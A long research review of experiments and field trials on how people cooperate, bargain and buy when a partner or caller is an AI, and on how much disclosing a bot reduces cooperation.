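Evidence about people's beliefs suggests that exploitation explains more of the gap than distrust, but distrust still accounts for much of the defection against machines. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, recorded the choices and predictions of 402 participants in a prisoner's dilemma. When participants defected against a partner labelled as an AI, they expected it to cooperate in 41 percent of cases and to defect in 59 percent, compared with 30 and 70 percent for a partner labelled as human.

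Overall cooperation was 50.7 percent with humans and 47.8 percent with AI, a difference that was not significant. Combining these figures shows that exploitation rose from about 15 percent of all decisions with humans to 21 percent with AI, while defection by people who expected defection fell from about 35 percent to 31. In this experiment, people distrusted the AI slightly less than they distrusted each other but exploited it more, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall cooperation rate.

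Some recent evidence points to distrust. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026), each member of a group decided how much to pay into a common pot. People contributed less, and expected the others to contribute less, when they knew that the others might consult an AI. But the partners were still people, and suspecting a person of taking cold advice from a machine is different from expecting the machine itself to defect.

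People's willingness to exploit machines in social dilemmas does not extend to every kind of joint work. Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Teammate Identity*, found that people put in about a third less effort to make up for teammates with human-like cues than for teammates openly labelled as artificial, although the teammates behaved identically. Perhaps people resent covering for a human who could have done more.

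Telling people that a disclosed bot is reliable should help where distrust keeps them from cooperating. A customer who must pay before the bot delivers is like the first player in the Trust game, who needs to believe that the other player will reciprocate. Reassurance should not help when the bot asks a customer to return a mistaken refund, because she is like the second player, who already has the money and doesn't need to trust the bot.

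In some situations, reassuring people that the machine will cooperate could make them more likely to defect. In the version of Chicken that the American participants played, defecting gains 30 points if the partner cooperates and loses 20 if the partner defects. A player who thinks the chance of cooperation is 50 percent can expect to gain 5 points by defecting. If the operator persuades her that the chance is 90 percent, the expected gain rises to 25. Drivers merging in traffic play something like Chicken, so they have more reason to cut in front of a self-driving car if they know it will give way.

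In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing people that a machine partner will cooperate might raise cooperation without closing the gap with human partners. Suppose that every American participant who expected the AI to defect had instead expected it to cooperate, and had behaved like those who already did. Cooperation would have risen from 36 to 54 percent. But the same change in expectations about a human partner would have raised cooperation from 49 to 71 percent, widening the gap from 13 to 17 percentage points. Even the 54 percent figure is probably too high, because people who intend to cooperate tend to assume that others will too. Some of those who expected cooperation were therefore already inclined to cooperate, and changing the other participants' expectations would not give them that inclination.

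Karpus and colleagues warned, based on their 2021 results, that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and legislators advertise it as benevolent by default. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the warning to rules that would require AI systems to cooperate with every user. It cites an evolutionary model in which a population adapts to playing against machines whose behaviour is fixed, and becomes less cooperative when the machines seem cooperative enough.

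Experiments with language models also suggest that a benevolent manner is not enough to bring cooperation up to the level between humans. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants met AI agents with a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, drew as much cooperation as humans draw from each other. If people exploit machines because they expect to feel no guilt and face no retaliation, an operator may get more cooperation by showing that the bot responds to bad treatment, or that a real person bears the loss.

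## Bargaining and other games with AI that is known, hidden or only possible

In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who distrusts machines, or doesn't mind exploiting them, can act on this only by defecting. In bargaining, she can offer a machine less than she would offer a person, refuse its offer, or hold out for better terms while the deal loses value. These reactions can work against each other, so telling people that their partner is a machine could make agreement either less or more likely.

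The simplest case is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the proposer wants to keep £7 out of £10. A responder who cared only about money would take the other £3, but people often refuse such offers, apparently to punish unfairness. If a responder refuses because a person's greed angers her, she should be more willing to accept £3 from a machine. But she might also hesitate to refuse a person because he would lose £7. If she doesn't care whether a machine loses £7, she should be more willing to refuse its offer.

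The label can also change the terms of a deal without preventing it. A proposer may offer a bot less than he would offer a person, and that difference would not show up in a count of agreements, so it makes sense to look at proposers and responders separately.

### Three-stage bargaining with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points in March 2026. Each student played ten rounds, with a random role and a new random match every time. Player 1 proposes a split. If Player 2 refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refuses that, he makes a final offer. If Player 2 refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each further stage multiplies Player 1's points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4.

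Two players who cared only about points, and knew this about each other, could find the terms by working backwards:

1. In stage 3, Player 2 would accept almost nothing, so Player 1 could keep all 100 points. After two delays they are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
2. In stage 2, Player 2 must therefore offer Player 1 at least 60 points, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. She keeps 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to her.
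3. In stage 1, Player 1 needs to offer only 16 points and keeps 84.

Almost nobody offered so little. Even against the machine, the average opening offer was close to 40.

The researchers split the students into three groups of 26. Students in the first group bargained with each other. Those in the second knowingly bargained with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Those in the third did the same, but under a payment rule that could pass the model's earnings on to another student. The model received the rules, its role and the history of the current round, but no advice on strategy.

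| | Human partner | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a human | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among those offers | 27 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 11 of 130 |
| Human acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Agreement in stage 1 | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| No agreement at all | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Human proposers offered the machine less than they offered other people. Fu and colleagues put the gap at 3.8 points, with a margin of error of just under 3 points, after controlling for the round and personal characteristics. Offers fell by about a point a round as the students learned how strong the first player's position was, but the gap between human and machine partners showed no clear change. Students playing as Player 1 averaged 56 points against GPT-5.4 and 51 against each other, partly because they made lower offers to the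 machine and partly because fewer negotiations with it collapsed.

As responders, the students accepted low offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as they accepted low offers from each other. The model offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening proposals. Refusing 40 can never earn a responder more, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 by stage 2. In the group where no human received the model's earnings, the students who refused then asked for about 81 points on average, worth 32, so they were giving up roughly 8 points by refusing.

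Some of them were probably punishing it, and others may not have understood the cost of delay. Acceptance of the model's low offers rose to nearly 100 percent in the later rounds, which suggests that misunderstanding caused some of the earlier refusals. Acceptance between humans changed much less. In the last five rounds, responders were significantly less likely to accept a low offer from a person than from GPT-5.4. This comparison depends on few refusals (15 between humans and 18 against the model over all ten rounds), but the questionnaire answers are consistent with it. Students who bargained with the model reported less anger and disappointment than those who bargained with people, and they less often reported retaliating against unfair offers.

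The time taken to agree did not differ significantly between human pairs, who reached stage 1.31 on average, and pairs with GPT-5.4, which reached stage 1.22 (p = 0.53). But 11 of the 130 negotiations between humans ended with nothing, compared with 5 of the 260 with the model. How the model bargains may explain much of this. When it refused an offer, it proposed giving the human 58 points on average, while students who refused one another's offers proposed giving 27. So the differences reflect the model's bargaining as well as the label.

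### Conflicting results on refusals

In some experiments, people respond differently to low offers from a machine than to low offers from a person. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) used a 21-round ultimatum game. Participants refused offers that gave them the smaller share more often when the offers came from an AI than when they came from a human, and refused offers that gave them the larger share less often when they came from an AI. If people took less offence at low offers from a machine, they would have refused those offers less often than a human's.

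Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. It also made no difference whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its gains, or whether the researchers explained it. This conflicts directly with the result of Borthakur and colleagues, who also used the ultimatum game. The Osaka result is easier to reconcile, because GPT-5.4 almost always made the same fairly mild offer of 40 points out of 100. That reveals little about how people would react to a machine that offered 10.

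People may also avoid a machine when they can choose their partner. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), responders in a 480-person ultimatum experiment chose between three opponents: a human, a human with an AI decision aid, and an autonomous AI acting for a human who took no part. Most chose a human opponent, and responders demanded more to accept a deal with the autonomous AI. The researchers also paid participants for accurately predicting how each opponent would behave. Most participants whose predictions made the AI the more profitable choice still avoided it.

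This result predates ChatGPT, and greater familiarity may have weakened the aversion since. But it suggests an effect of disclosure that the Osaka experiment could not have detected. Students there had to bargain with whichever partner the computer assigned, whereas a customer who learns that a seller is a bot can go to another seller. Even if disclosure doesn't change the terms people accept from a company's bot, the company could still lose customers who never start negotiating.

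A machine can also do well against people who know what it is. In *Haggling with a bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers negotiate wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. Fu and colleagues, who review the study, report that the results mostly resembled those of earlier negotiations between humans. The models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could only exchange structured offers.

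### When a person receives the machine's earnings

The Osaka condition with a human beneficiary is closer to commercial practice than the one in which nobody is paid for the machine's points, because a company's bot bargains on somebody's behalf. In the human-beneficiary condition, a student had a 50 percent chance of being paid her own earnings from one randomly chosen round. Otherwise she received what an AI in the same role had earned against another student. A student who refused GPT-5.4's offer could therefore reduce somebody else's pay.

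With a beneficiary, acceptance of low offers rose from 86 to 98 percent, and agreement came significantly earlier (p = 0.04). All of the change in first-stage agreement came from human responders, who accepted 112 of 130 opening offers without a beneficiary and 127 of 130 with one. The model accepted about 84 percent of human offers in both conditions.

The evidence for the increase in acceptance is weaker than the headline test suggests, because that test treats repeated choices by the same 26 people as independent. Its p-value is below 0.001, but a regression that accounts for the repetition gives a p-value of about 0.02.

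To avoid hinting at the desired behaviour, the researchers also left the students to work out the consequence for themselves, telling them only that their payment might depend on an AI's earnings. Most students understood the rule, but many said that it had little influence on their decisions. Because a student's own earnings counted only half of the time, refusing an offer cost her half as much on average. This side effect should have made refusals more common, which would have worked against the result.

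The beneficiary did not significantly raise the offers that human proposers made. Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers had such a strong position, especially against the AI, that mild concern for someone else could not overcome the temptation to use it. They infer the stronger position against the AI from proposers' higher earnings there, but proposers earned more partly because they offered less, so the explanation is somewhat circular. The estimated increase of 0.2 points also has a margin of error of about 3.3, so the true effect could be large enough to make up most of the 3.8 points by which offers to the machine fell short.

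Ozkes and colleagues likewise found that people gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had Americans bargain in groups of three over 12 points. The final sample had 2,234 participants. Any two players could settle by staying on the same split for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. The points lost value continuously and were worthless after two minutes.

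Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Each player saw the other two players' labels but not their own. The researchers told some groups that the AI players were autonomous agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about £0.73 a round and those labelled as human £0.88, a gap of about 18 percent. Opening offers gave opponents labelled as AI 0.73 points less than those labelled as human. Players labelled as AI also joined slightly fewer final agreements, 83.5 percent of rounds compared with 88.2, but the researchers attribute 71 percent of the earnings gap to worse terms in the agreements they did join. The gap remained when all three players accepted the deal, and it did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

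Players labelled as autonomous AI earned £0.160 less than those labelled as human, and players labelled as delegates earned £0.148 less. Given the margin of error, delegation could have cut the gap by as much as half, but the estimate is no evidence that it did. About 9 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the supposed AI players were machines, so disbelief could explain only a small part of the results.

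These findings may fit together if people are reluctant to destroy another person's money but no more willing to share with that person's machine. In Osaka, the beneficiary had a clear effect only on refusals, which reduce the total payout, sometimes to zero. In the three-player game, giving less to an AI leaves more for the other players. This explanation is a guess, and the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the wording. The phrase "delegated their decisions to an AI" explicitly mentions the human, but it may also make that person look lazy.

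### When the AI is only a possibility

People often don't know whether they are dealing with a machine, but most experiments label every partner and so leave this case out. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) included it in an online experiment with 2,905 participants recruited in the United Kingdom. The machine was the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. It always decided on behalf of a real participant, who received the resulting payoff.

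Participants played each of five games once in each role, without learning what their partners had done. In the transparent versions, they made two choices per role, one that would apply if a human had made the partner's decision and one that would apply if ChatGPT had. Sometimes chance determined whether ChatGPT decided for the partner, and sometimes the partner chose to delegate to it. In the opaque version, partners could delegate secretly, so participants made a single choice without knowing whether a human or ChatGPT had decided.

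The games were the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the trust game and a coordination game. In the trust game, a sender could pass on 2 units of money, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver could return any part of the 6. In the coordination game, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. Most people chose Earth.

| Participant's decision | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
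|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the Trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returns in the Trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All these differences are statistically significant, although the last is tiny. Participants demanded barely more from ChatGPT than from a human, which is closer to the Osaka result than to the higher refusal rates in the 21-round game.

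The Trust game results differ from those of Karpus and colleagues, whose American participants trusted an AI as much as a human and then exploited it without much guilt. In this study, trust fell by 12 percentage points, while the amount returned fell by only 8 percent. Participants may have exploited ChatGPT less because a real person would bear the loss, but the games also differed in their payoffs and available choices. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation fell by 6 points in both studies. The British sample was large enough for that difference to be significant, so the earlier study may have missed some distrust.

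Dvorak and colleagues averaged the decisions into an index from 0 to 1, with higher values for choices that tend to raise payoffs. When ChatGPT took over at random, the index was 0.65 for choices aimed at the AI and 0.69 for choices aimed at a human. When the partner had deliberately delegated, it was 0.63 for the AI and 0.71 for a human. When participants did not know who had decided, it was 0.71.

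People who were unsure therefore behaved as if they were dealing with a human, even though partners delegated 41 percent of decisions in the opaque version and participants expected a good deal of delegation. Someone who weighed the two possibilities by their actual frequency would have scored about 0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68. Participants are also unlikely to have forgotten about ChatGPT, since each had just decided whether to delegate the same kind of decision. Perhaps they would rather risk being generous to a machine than being mean to a person, which would matter to a firm that is considering not disclosing its bot.

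The way the researchers asked the question may exaggerate the difference. Participants in the transparent versions stated their choices for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which encourages people to treat the two differently. Those in the opaque version made only one choice. A better test would tell one group only that the partner was ChatGPT, and another only that it might be.

The index measures how people reacted, not how much they earned. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and made more generous offers than people did in the ultimatum game. Its involvement therefore raised average expected payoffs in those three games, even though participants treated it worse. In the trust game, ChatGPT often returned little, so senders had some reason to distrust it, but they had no way of knowing this.

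Participants delegated 41 percent of decisions when they could do so secretly and 38 percent when their partner would know. Secret delegation ranged from 28 percent in the Stag Hunt to 55 percent for the decision to send money in the Trust game. These rates are probably higher than they would be outside the experiment, because participants who delegated did not have to write a justification for their decision. That was true in both versions, so it does not explain the difference of 3 percentage points. Participants also rated secret delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation.

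Another 647 people tried to pick out ChatGPT's decisions from pairs of human and AI decisions. When they saw only the decisions, they beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time because ChatGPT never defected. When they also saw written reasons, they beat chance in every game except the planets game. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's and often referred to expected payoffs. A current model could presumably write more like a participant, so hiding that a partner is a machine is likely to be easier now than it was in 2023.

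Participants who had used ChatGPT before the study reacted to it no better than those who had not. Adapting ChatGPT to the person it represented did not help either. The adaptation used that person's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. The index was 0.66 with the adaptation and 0.65 without it.

### What is known about negotiation

None of these experiments had people haggle back and forth with an AI that was disclosed to one group and hidden from another. Fu and colleagues did not test a hidden AI. Godazgar and colleagues varied the label, but the "AI" was always a person, so they measured how much a machine that bargained exactly as people do would lose from disclosure. Dvorak and colleagues compared games where people knew their partner was an AI with games where it only might be, and their ultimatum game allowed just one offer and one answer.

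Some other studies that sound relevant have the same gap. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in a trading game, but people never traded with models. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents with and without a label, but in a social dilemma.

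The evidence is best for opening offers. The proposer moves before the partner has done anything in that round, so a hidden machine and a human should look the same to her. Comparing offers to a human with offers to an openly labelled machine therefore comes close to measuring the disclosure cost. Offers to the AI were lower by 3.5 percent of the total in Osaka, 2.8 percent in the British ultimatum game and about 6 percent in the American three-player game, even though the three experiments used different machines or none at all. A firm whose bot waits for the other side to open should expect to lose a few percent of the sum at stake by disclosing that it is a bot.

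The existing studies don't establish whether people refuse low offers more or less often when a machine makes them. People refused low offers from an AI more often than those from people in one experiment and about equally often in others, while the experienced students in Osaka refused them less often. There is even less evidence about negotiations in ordinary language, where a bot can give reasons, flatter or bluff. Disclosure might make people discount the bot's arguments, or make them more willing to believe that its stated limit is real.

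## Field experiments with sales and dispatch calls

Companies that already phone people with a bot can run a comparison that most laboratories avoid. They can have the bot say it is a machine on some calls and not on others, then count how many people buy. Two such trials, one with loan offers and one with delivery jobs, measured directly how much disclosure reduced cooperation. The people who answered had real money or work at stake and could hang up at any time.

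### A loan offer by telephone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted sales call. The caller offered to renew the customer's loan on promotional terms available for 24 hours. Inexperienced workers called one group and proficient workers called another. A bot called the other four groups, which differed only in when, if ever, customers learned that it was a bot: never, before the conversation, after the conversation, or after they had decided whether to buy.

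When customers were not told they were talking to a bot, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. For every 100 sales the undisclosed bot made, the disclosed bot would therefore have made about 20, and an inexperienced worker about 25.

The 79.7 percent fall is relative. If the hidden bot sold to 20 percent of customers, the disclosed bot sold to about 4 percent, and if the hidden bot sold to 5 percent, the disclosed bot sold to about 1 percent. The first case would mean four times as many lost sales per thousand calls as the second. With about 1,000 customers in each group, chance could not plausibly explain either gap.

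Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Purchases were still lower after Luo and colleagues accounted for unanswered calls and hang-ups, so people hanging up at the announcement don't fully explain the drop. In surveys after the call, customers rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. However, software that analysed the recordings scored the undisclosed bot as highly as the proficient workers on both knowledge and empathy, according to *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student report on the trial's data.

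The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In their account, the announcement lowered customers' opinion of the bot, which shortened the calls and reduced purchases. The researchers randomised the announcement but not the customers' opinions, so the trial is better evidence that the announcement reduced purchases than that it did so in this way. Customers who end a call early hear little of what the bot knows, and may rate it poorly for that reason. It is also doubtful that shorter calls reduced purchases, since agreeing to a loan takes longer than refusing one.

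Customers who had used AI before reacted less badly to the announcement. They may have differed in other ways, such as being younger or more comfortable buying by phone, so this does not prove that experience with AI reduces the loss. In the British experiment with ChatGPT, people who had already used it treated it no better than those who hadn't.

### Announcing the bot after the pitch

INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists the two later announcements separately, and they need different interpretations. An announcement after the purchase decision cannot affect that decision. These customers decided without being told they were dealing with a bot, so a high purchase rate is to be expected. Researchers could have learned something from this group only by counting how many customers cancelled once they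 knew.

Customers who were told after the conversation, but before deciding, that they had been talking to a machine bought significantly more often than those told at the start. This suggests that most customers had no fixed objection to taking a loan from a machine. The early announcement apparently reduced purchases by changing how they listened to the offer.

A less flattering explanation is that many customers had made up their minds by the end of the pitch, while they still thought a person was recommending the loan, and did not want to reopen the question. Telling them just before they decide corrects their belief about the caller, but it does not undo the false belief's effect on their opinion of the loan. Whether the law allows such a late announcement is a separate matter.

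Purchase rates also leave out how people feel when they learn that the caller is a machine. In May 2026 Australia's ADM+S Centre described a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who was calling about property sales, was not a person. The article's title, *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), suggests the reaction. If she had agreed to something before she realised, the call would have counted as a success in a sales trial.

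### Calls to truck drivers

The other trial took place on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive calls from different versions of the platform's dispatch bot. The calls took place in 2022 or earlier, so the bot predates current language models.

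The plain version greeted the driver, introduced itself as the dispatcher, asked whether the driver still worked a certain route, and described a load. If the driver asked about pay, it said that somebody would discuss the price later. The disclosed version also said in its greeting that it was the company's "AI customer service". Other versions used interjections such as "well" and "super", filler words such as "that, uh", or both. One version included the disclosure and both kinds of humanlike cue.

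The regression results that Xu, Dai and Yan give in their *Online Appendix* imply roughly these rates for four of the six versions:

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, hidden | 85% | 35% |
| Plain, disclosed | 74% | 36% |
| Humanlike cues, hidden | 92% | 49% |
| Humanlike cues, disclosed | 87% | 50% |

Disclosing the plain bot cut the response rate by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The "11%" in the article's abstract is a difference in percentage points, since 11 points is 13 percent of 85. A driver has to pick up the phone before hearing the disclosure, so "responding" presumably means staying on the line and answering the bot.

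Disclosing the bot did not reduce the share of drivers who showed interest in the load. Among those who responded, interest was about 7.5 points higher when the bot was disclosed than when it was hidden. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out would have turned the load down anyway. If so, disclosure led to fewer conversations but lost the platform hardly any drivers who would have taken the load.

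Humanlike cues had a larger effect than disclosure. Interjections alone raised interest by 10 points, and filler words alone raised it by 20. Xu and colleagues report that the cues also lengthened conversations by at least 24.9 percent, although the increase from interjections alone was not significant on the appendix's main measure of length.

The article reports that a bot combining humanlike cues with disclosure still got better results than the plain bot that did not disclose. The improvement was almost entirely in interest, as the 2-point rise in responses was not significant. Disclosure lowered the humanlike bot's response rate by 5.5 points, half the drop for the plain bot, and again did not reduce interest. The smaller drop would be less welcome if the hesitations made some drivers doubt or forget the announcement, which response rates cannot rule out. It is also an open question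 whether using such cues is honest at all.

Xu and colleagues say one plausible explanation is that the cues made drivers trust the bot more. Their evidence is that drivers were more likely to give information to the versions with filler words. This evidence is indirect, because people who talk for longer tend to reveal more whether or not they trust the caller.

Interested drivers also might not have gone on to make a delivery, since they had not yet heard the price. The study graded interest as high, medium or low, and most of the gains from humanlike cues were in medium and low interest. Only the version with filler words alone clearly increased the number of highly interested drivers. Disclosing that the plain bot was a machine made no significant difference in any grade.

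### Why the loan offer lost so much more

Disclosure cut the loan bot's sales by 80 percent and the dispatch bot's responses by 13 percent. The gap between the trials is larger when the outcomes compared are more similar. The dispatch trial's closest equivalent to a purchase is interest in the load, where the best estimate of the loss is zero and the margin of error allows for a fall of no more than about 7 percent. This gives some reason to doubt that the gap arises because buying something is a bigger commitment than answering a question.

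The loan result also differs from the results of the games. In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, disclosure lowered the bot's cooperation rate of 51% by about 10 percentage points, or a fifth. Something unusual about the sales call therefore probably explains the difference.

The two trials differed in many ways, and neither varied the kind of offer, so the following explanations are conjecture. An empty truck earns nothing, so a driver looking for work has a good reason to hear about a load from a person or a machine. A customer who gets an unexpected call about a loan was not looking for one, and may welcome an excuse to hang up. The borrower also made a larger commitment by taking on a debt, whereas the driver agreed only to discuss a price.

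The callers' different jobs may also explain the difference in results. A loan seller has to persuade customers, who may care whether it understands their finances. Empathy matters little when a dispatcher is reading out a route and a type of cargo. This is the best supported of these explanations because it fits the survey answers in the loan trial, but nobody tested it by giving the same bot both jobs.

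Drivers may have cooperated more with the dispatch bot because they were used to its calls. When Xu and colleagues later examined the records of 1,000 randomly chosen drivers, 572 had received chatbot calls both before and after the platform introduced the humanlike cues. Some drivers in the trial had probably worked out that the plain voice was a machine, which would make the measured drop in cooperation too small. The loan customers also knew their lender, but they may not have dealt with its bot before.

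The wording of the disclosure may also matter. The disclosed dispatch bot called itself "AI customer service" and then, in its next turn, "the dispatcher", as the hidden bot did. A driver half listening on a noisy road could easily have missed the first phrase or concluded that a person had taken over, so a blunter announcement might have reduced cooperation more.

### Costs that appear after the call

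Both trials measured what people did during or soon after one call, but a firm's use of a machine can affect its customers for much longer. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to collect late payments. Their results show a machine penalty rather than a disclosure cost.

The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days of delinquency and human callers after that, and others to human callers throughout. By day 5, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, in present value, than the human callers. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments.

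Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and more likely to break the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which is consistent with the American experiments in which participants felt little guilt about exploiting an AI. This explanation is a guess for the debt trial, because the AI callers also held shorter and more uniform conversations and may have been less persuasive.

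### Whether a lost sale harms the customer

Sales figures do not show whether the customers who declined were worse off, and with loans the answer can differ between borrowers. The lender in the debt study charged most borrowers 24 percent interest a year, and late fees ran at 36.5 percent a year on top of that. A customer about to miss a payment might therefore save money by renewing a loan, while a customer who would otherwise have paid it off would owe 240 yuan in interest for each 1,000 yuan kept for another year. If both hang up because the bot is disclosed, the first loses any savings from renewing and the second avoids the extra interest.

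In the press release, Luo argued that bots increase consumer welfare because firms that save on labour can charge less. That depends on whether firms pass on the savings, and purchase rates don't measure that.

Truck drivers' interests are easier to separate from the platform's. The platform usually offers each order to about ten drivers, so it can still fill the order if one refuses to talk to a machine. A driver who wanted the work and hung up would lose more than the platform would. The figures on drivers' interest in the orders suggest that few drivers were in this position.

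Other field experiments have measured how customers and job applicants fared, but without comparing a hidden machine with a disclosed one. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a bank trial in which customers followed investment advice more closely when it came from a banker working with an AI than when it came from the AI alone, and were better off as a result. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, so customers who resisted the purely automated version were probably giving up money. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found that job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, an advantage they would have missed by refusing to speak to the machine. These results make it more plausible that disclosure sometimes harms the people it informs, but an adviser or interviewer has different incentives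 from a seller.

### Trials with current language models

The largest recent trial of sales bots that run on language models suggests that they can do well while openly labelled as bots. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent built on an open-weight language model, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Its greeting included "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that already had staffed chat, Tannenbaum randomly assigned visitors to Javo, the site's own employees or other options. Of the visitors who wrote to Javo, 11.26 percent bought, booked or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who wrote to an employee. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent statistical review.

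The trial had no hidden version of Javo, so it does not measure how much disclosure reduced sales. But a loss as large as the one in the loan trial is hard to believe here. If disclosure had reduced Javo's sales by 79.7 percent, as it did in the loan trial, a hidden Javo would have converted about 55 percent of the people who wrote to it, five times as many as experienced staff did. If a hidden Javo's conversion rate could have been at most a quarter higher than the staff's, disclosure reduced sales to these visitors by no more than about 20 percent.

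This estimate leaves out everyone who saw the greeting and decided not to write. Tannenbaum reports that 8.07 percent of visitors wrote to Javo and 5.80 percent to the human chat. This difference isn't good evidence that the label put nobody off, because the Javo figure covers all 100 sites, while the human figure covers only the 20 staffed ones and includes hours when visitors found a message form instead of a person. Website visitors start the conversation themselves and usually want something, which makes them more like the truck drivers than the loan customers.

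The bot's skill at selling evidently still mattered after people were told it was a machine. With the same greeting, Javo converted 21.6 percent more of the people who wrote to it than an agent running on GPT-5.2 did.

Recent telephone trials have mostly varied factors other than disclosure. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared voices and phrasing in five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls. They found that gentle and stern voices both persuaded people better than flirtatious ones. With samples of that size, a firm could precisely measure even a small loss of cooperation from disclosure.

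*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which a language-model agent was to telephone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. The agent would tell half of them why an AI was calling, for example because this could get them an earlier appointment. The other half would hear only the agent's name and the purpose of the call. If that shorter introduction does not mention AI, the trial cannot separate the effect of disclosing that the caller is a machine from the effect of justifying its use. The calls were due to end in December 2025, and the registry entry lists no results.

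## What pooled results and null findings show

In the experiments described so far, cooperation falls by widely different amounts when people know their partner is a machine. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, can show whether such differences follow a pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human.

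### Four averages that bear on cooperation

Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which the machine and the human had the same role and performed equally well, so that poor performance by a machine would not be mistaken for an effect of its being a machine. The partners' voices and appearance could still differ. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and none used generative AI. Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning, or had a hidden person controlling them.

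Because the studies measured people's responses on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the average response to machines minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation and slightly adjusted for small samples. A negative g means people showed less of the response with a machine. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Zhou and colleagues calculated a separate average for each of 23 kinds of response, four of which relate to cooperation.

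| Kind of response | Example | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | Sharing money in a dictator game | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | Feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | Choosing a move while anticipating the partner's | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | Taking a risk that depends on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

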